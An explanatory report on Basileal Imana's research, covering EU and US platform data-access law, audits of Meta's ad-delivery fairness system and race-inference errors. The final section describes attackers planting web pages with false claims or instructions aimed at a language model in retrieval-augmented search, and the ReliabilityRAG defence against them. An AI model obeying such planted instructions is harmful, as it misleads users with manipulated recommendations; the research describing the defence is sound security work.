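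The DSA's strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission can fine their providers up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Article 40 gives researchers one route to public data and another to platforms' internal data. The second route opened only on 29 October 2025 (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025).

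National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none in September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Applicants must belong to an academic institution, meet strict data security standards and apply separately for each platform. They do not have to be based in the EU, so Imana could apply from Princeton, but only to study risks within the EU.

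It's also unclear whether Article 40 covers his proposal. The Act doesn't define "data", and platforms prefer to read it as ready-made, aggregated datasets, according to a summary of Annabell's argument in *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). Imana's auditor would ask the platform to compute something new, which probably falls outside that reading.

The DSA separately requires large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found that the auditors used methods inherited from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, and lacked technical depth when they assessed algorithms.

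PATA is still a bill. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced it on 1 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). The bill tracker PolicySoup still lists it there in *S. 3292 (119th) Legislative Design*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Its wording might suit Imana's framework better than the DSA's. Researchers would submit projects to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to make sure approved research could go ahead under strict privacy protections, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026).

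In the paper, Imana and his co-authors saw signs that platforms were opening up voluntarily, such as new research programmes at Facebook and YouTube. Access has since become harder on some major platforms. Twitter, now X, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). The Commission later fined X in a case that included researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

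In December 2022, Imana and colleagues wrote on a poster about the framework that their next step was to find an ad platform to implement it. No platform is publicly known to have done so. The closest existing arrangement is the outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance with its legal settlement over housing ads. Imana and his co-authors again used black-box methods to study the effects of that settlement, in a paper that won an award in 2025, according to ANT Lab's *new conference best paper "External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts"* (2025).

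## What has he done at Princeton, and what is his present role?

After his PhD, Imana became a postdoctoral research associate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The post is for people with recent doctorates who work on the relationship between technology and society, and the center's priorities include privacy, security and digital platforms, according to Princeton University's *Postdoctoral Research Associate or More Senior Researcher*. Korolova had moved to Princeton in 2022 and was an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs there in March 2026, according to UBC Statistics' *SEDI Seminar Series* (2026). Imana kept working with Korolova and Heidemann and began to publish with Zeyu Shen of Princeton's computer science department, who had written with Korolova in 2021 about how to allocate ads when some advertisers want a diverse audience.

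Imana also held a foundation fellowship in 2023–2024, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Basileal Imana*. He told the endowment that its emphasis on infrastructure matched his view of social media as critical infrastructure, and that he wanted to get better at explaining his research to non-technical audiences. At Princeton he was extending his audits to education, credit and insurance ads. He was also becoming interested in digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems through which governments deliver services. He thought it could make those services more accessible, but wanted to study the risks of security breaches, digital inequality and misused data. He recommended the blog *AI Snake Oil* for telling AI's real benefits from the hype.

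The latest firm evidence of his post is from September 2025, when *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) listed the Princeton center as his affiliation. A July 2026 copy of the USC/ISI lab directory still lists him as a current postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, but the directory is undated, and lists of former students are often out of date.

### What Meta agreed to

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over allegations of discriminatory advertising. It agreed to bring the gender and racial make-up of a housing ad's actual audience closer to that of its eligible audience, meaning the recently active users who fit the advertiser's targeting. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this, and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the settlement's terms and the system's effects in *External Evaluation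 of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. According to ANT Lab, the paper won one of three best-paper awards at that year's FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing.

The settlement depends on two ratios. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received on Meta in the past 30 days, so heavy users count for more than light ones. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

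Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move 10% of all impressions from women to men to close the gap. The same formula applies to race, with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

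Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep gender variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads and racial variance at or below 10% for 81%. It must also keep gender variance at or below 5% for 84.5% of these ads and racial variance at or below 5% for 61%.

While an ad is running, the VRS measures its variance at intervals and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in the ad auction for particular users to correct the balance. The software that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and a measurement of the ad's variance, to which Meta has added noise for differential privacy. Meta designed it not to receive any individual's race or gender. Advertisers don't see the adjustments or what they cost.

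Imana and colleagues questioned some of this secrecy. Meta had not disclosed its value of ε, even to Guidehouse, the firm that checks its compliance. They also doubted that the racial estimates needed so much protection, because the method is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can apply it. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse recalculates the variance from summary figures that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads and gets no information on costs.

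### Gaps in the terms

Imana and his co-authors argued that Meta could comply fully without giving more people access to opportunities, because the settlement counts impressions and not reach. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions are evenly split and the variance is zero.

The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it gets a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could meet the 81% target for race by correcting small ads and leaving the largest 19% alone. To estimate how much that would matter, the team analyzed nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and reach. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of the 1.3 billion impressions. This scenario is hypothetical, and housing ads may follow a different pattern. But Guidehouse already receives the number of impressions for each ad, so it could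 check whether the ads that miss the limit are mostly large ones.

The terms also do not rule out levelling down, in which a platform makes outcomes equal by giving the better-served group less instead of giving the other group more.

### The same ad, with and without the VRS

To measure the effects of the VRS, the researchers had to run the same ad with and without it. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and declared ads come under the VRS. The team therefore made two copies of ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial products, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They tested each ad for effects by race and by gender on three audiences of North Carolina voters, which made 36 pairs. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions.

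The VRS worked by the settlement's own measure. For race, the variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it fell below 5%. There was less to correct for gender, since the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

Meta does not give advertisers the eligible ratio, so this result depends on an estimate. The team used the average delivery ratio of their own VRS ads, 42% Black and 58% white. Comparing the ads with their own average makes them look closer to the target than they may be. But a separate check supports the estimate, since about 43% of the users Meta matched to the uploaded voter lists were Black.

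The VRS copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. The hair-product ad showed levelling down. In four of its six comparisons, the VRS copy reached fewer people in both groups. (The authors later corrected an error in the figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.)

The figures for reach and cost are less certain than the result for race. The two copies ran on separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so rival advertisers may have affected them differently. Imana's earlier paired ads had shared an audience. Repeating the test on three audiences reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The design also assumes that the housing label changes nothing else about how Meta delivers an ad.

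The team then labelled the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. Black users made up 43 to 44% of its audience under the housing label, 55 to 60% under the job and credit labels, and 60 to 65% with no label. Meta's voluntary extension therefore had little effect on this ad's audience, though one ad can't show how the VRS affects job ads in general. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job ads, and Imana and his co-authors asked it to publish the targets it does use.

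### Splitting the budget

Imana and his co-authors also tested a simpler approach. They split $20 equally among four separate campaigns, aimed at white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under the VRS. For every group, the split campaigns reached more people in the vast majority of comparisons, and at a lower cost per person. Lodewijk Gelauff and others had tested a more sophisticated version of the idea before the settlement.

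Housing advertisers could not easily split their budgets equally between demographic groups themselves, since Facebook stopped them from targeting by gender in 2019. Meta would have to do it for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach.

The experiment compared budget-splitting with the VRS but not with an ordinary ad, so it did not show whether fairness itself has a cost. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) found that it does. The two Cornell researchers worked with a state government agency that was using Google search ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in its campaign to maximise clicks, 55% of the impressions with a known gender went to men. Google also lists many users' gender as "unknown", and separate campaigns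 for men and women miss these users, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke therefore aimed some campaigns at one gender and others at one gender plus the unknown users.

The single-gender campaigns lowered the male share to 52.2%. Those that included users of unknown gender barely changed it, at 54.7%, but cost less. Both cost more per thousand impressions than the agency's original campaign. Budget-splitting may therefore be cheaper than the VRS, as Imana found, but still more expensive than doing nothing. The comparison is rough because Google search works differently from Facebook. The split campaigns also ran for six weeks in early 2025, after the original had ended, so changes in ad prices could account for part of the difference.

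### When the guess about race is wrong

Auditors also have to deal with users whose labels are wrong. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what such errors do to an audit with paired ads. Only a few states publish voters' race. Elsewhere an auditor would have to infer it, typically with the method Meta uses, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to a racial group from their surname and where they live. (The paper itself names three authors. The USC lab's catalogue lists it under Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), with Shen as a fourth.)

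The researchers applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters, whose recorded race they could check. They assigned a race when the probability passed 50%, the threshold Meta uses. About 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were white, and another 3% belonged to other groups. Of those it labelled white, 14% were Black.

Suppose a platform delivers one ad evenly but shows a second ad to Black users 13% less often than it should and to white users 13% more often. With correct labels, Black users would make up 43.5% of the second ad's audience instead of 50%, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. But half of the people on the auditor's "Black" list are not Black, and the platform shows most of them the ad more often. With the error rates from North Carolina, the auditor would measure a gap of only about 2.2 points. With 650 viewers per ad, only a gap of about 4.6 points or more would be significant,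 so the auditor would miss a real bias.

Imana and his co-authors proved that, under their assumptions, wrong labels can only hide skew, though they had thought the errors might also exaggerate it. Under the same assumptions, the errors create no skew where the algorithm is neutral, because they affect both ads alike. The main assumption is that the algorithm responds to people's actual race, or to behaviour closely tied to it, rather than to BISG's estimate.

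Their correction starts with the platform's report of how many people from the "Black" list and the "white" list saw an ad. The auditor also knows roughly how many people on each list are mislabelled, and uses these figures to solve for the overall delivery rate and the strength of the skew. The auditor then estimates how many viewers were actually Black and how many were actually white, and runs the usual significance test on those estimates.

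In simulations with a target audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected biases that cut delivery to Black users by about 8% to 26%, which the uncorrected test missed. Larger audiences and a stricter threshold for assigning race also made the uncorrected test more sensitive. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but a higher threshold leaves the auditor fewer people to choose from.

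The simulations probably make the correction look better than it is, because they modelled only the average error. In the example above, the correction has to nearly triple the measured gap, and it would also magnify a gap that arose by chance. The significance test doesn't account for this, so an auditor would probably find skew in a neutral algorithm more often than the intended 5% of the time. Imana and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't modelled the variation in the errors, and left that and tests with real ads to future work.

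They also warned that BISG's errors could affect the VRS, though they did not test this. The VRS evaluation is somewhat reassuring because it used the race in voters' records, not BISG estimates, and still found that the system brought delivery of housing-labelled ads close to the expected balance of Black and white users.

### Planted pages in AI search

Imana returned to security with *ReliabilityRAG*, to which he and Shen contributed equally. Some search engines now have a language model write an answer from the web pages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A company that wants the model to recommend its product can plant a page containing false claims or instructions to the model. *ReliabilityRAG* presents a defence based on search rankings, which earlier defences had ignored. Search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, so an attacker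 will find it harder to get a page to the top of the results than further down.

The language model first answers the question from each page separately. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict. The system then looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict, and if two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. The language model writes its final answer from those pages alone. With 20 pages or fewer, a computer can quickly check every set. For longer lists, the system draws smaller samples that favour the more reliable pages and combines the results.

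The authors proved that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and the second model makes few enough mistakes, the chance that a planted page gets past the defence shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. In their experiments, the defence resisted attacks better than earlier methods and stayed accurate when there was no attack. The proof assumes that a planted page will usually contradict the honest ones, which is reasonable for a question with one right answer, such as which car sells best. But if someone asks for a list of good hotels, a planted page might add a name without contradicting the honest ones.
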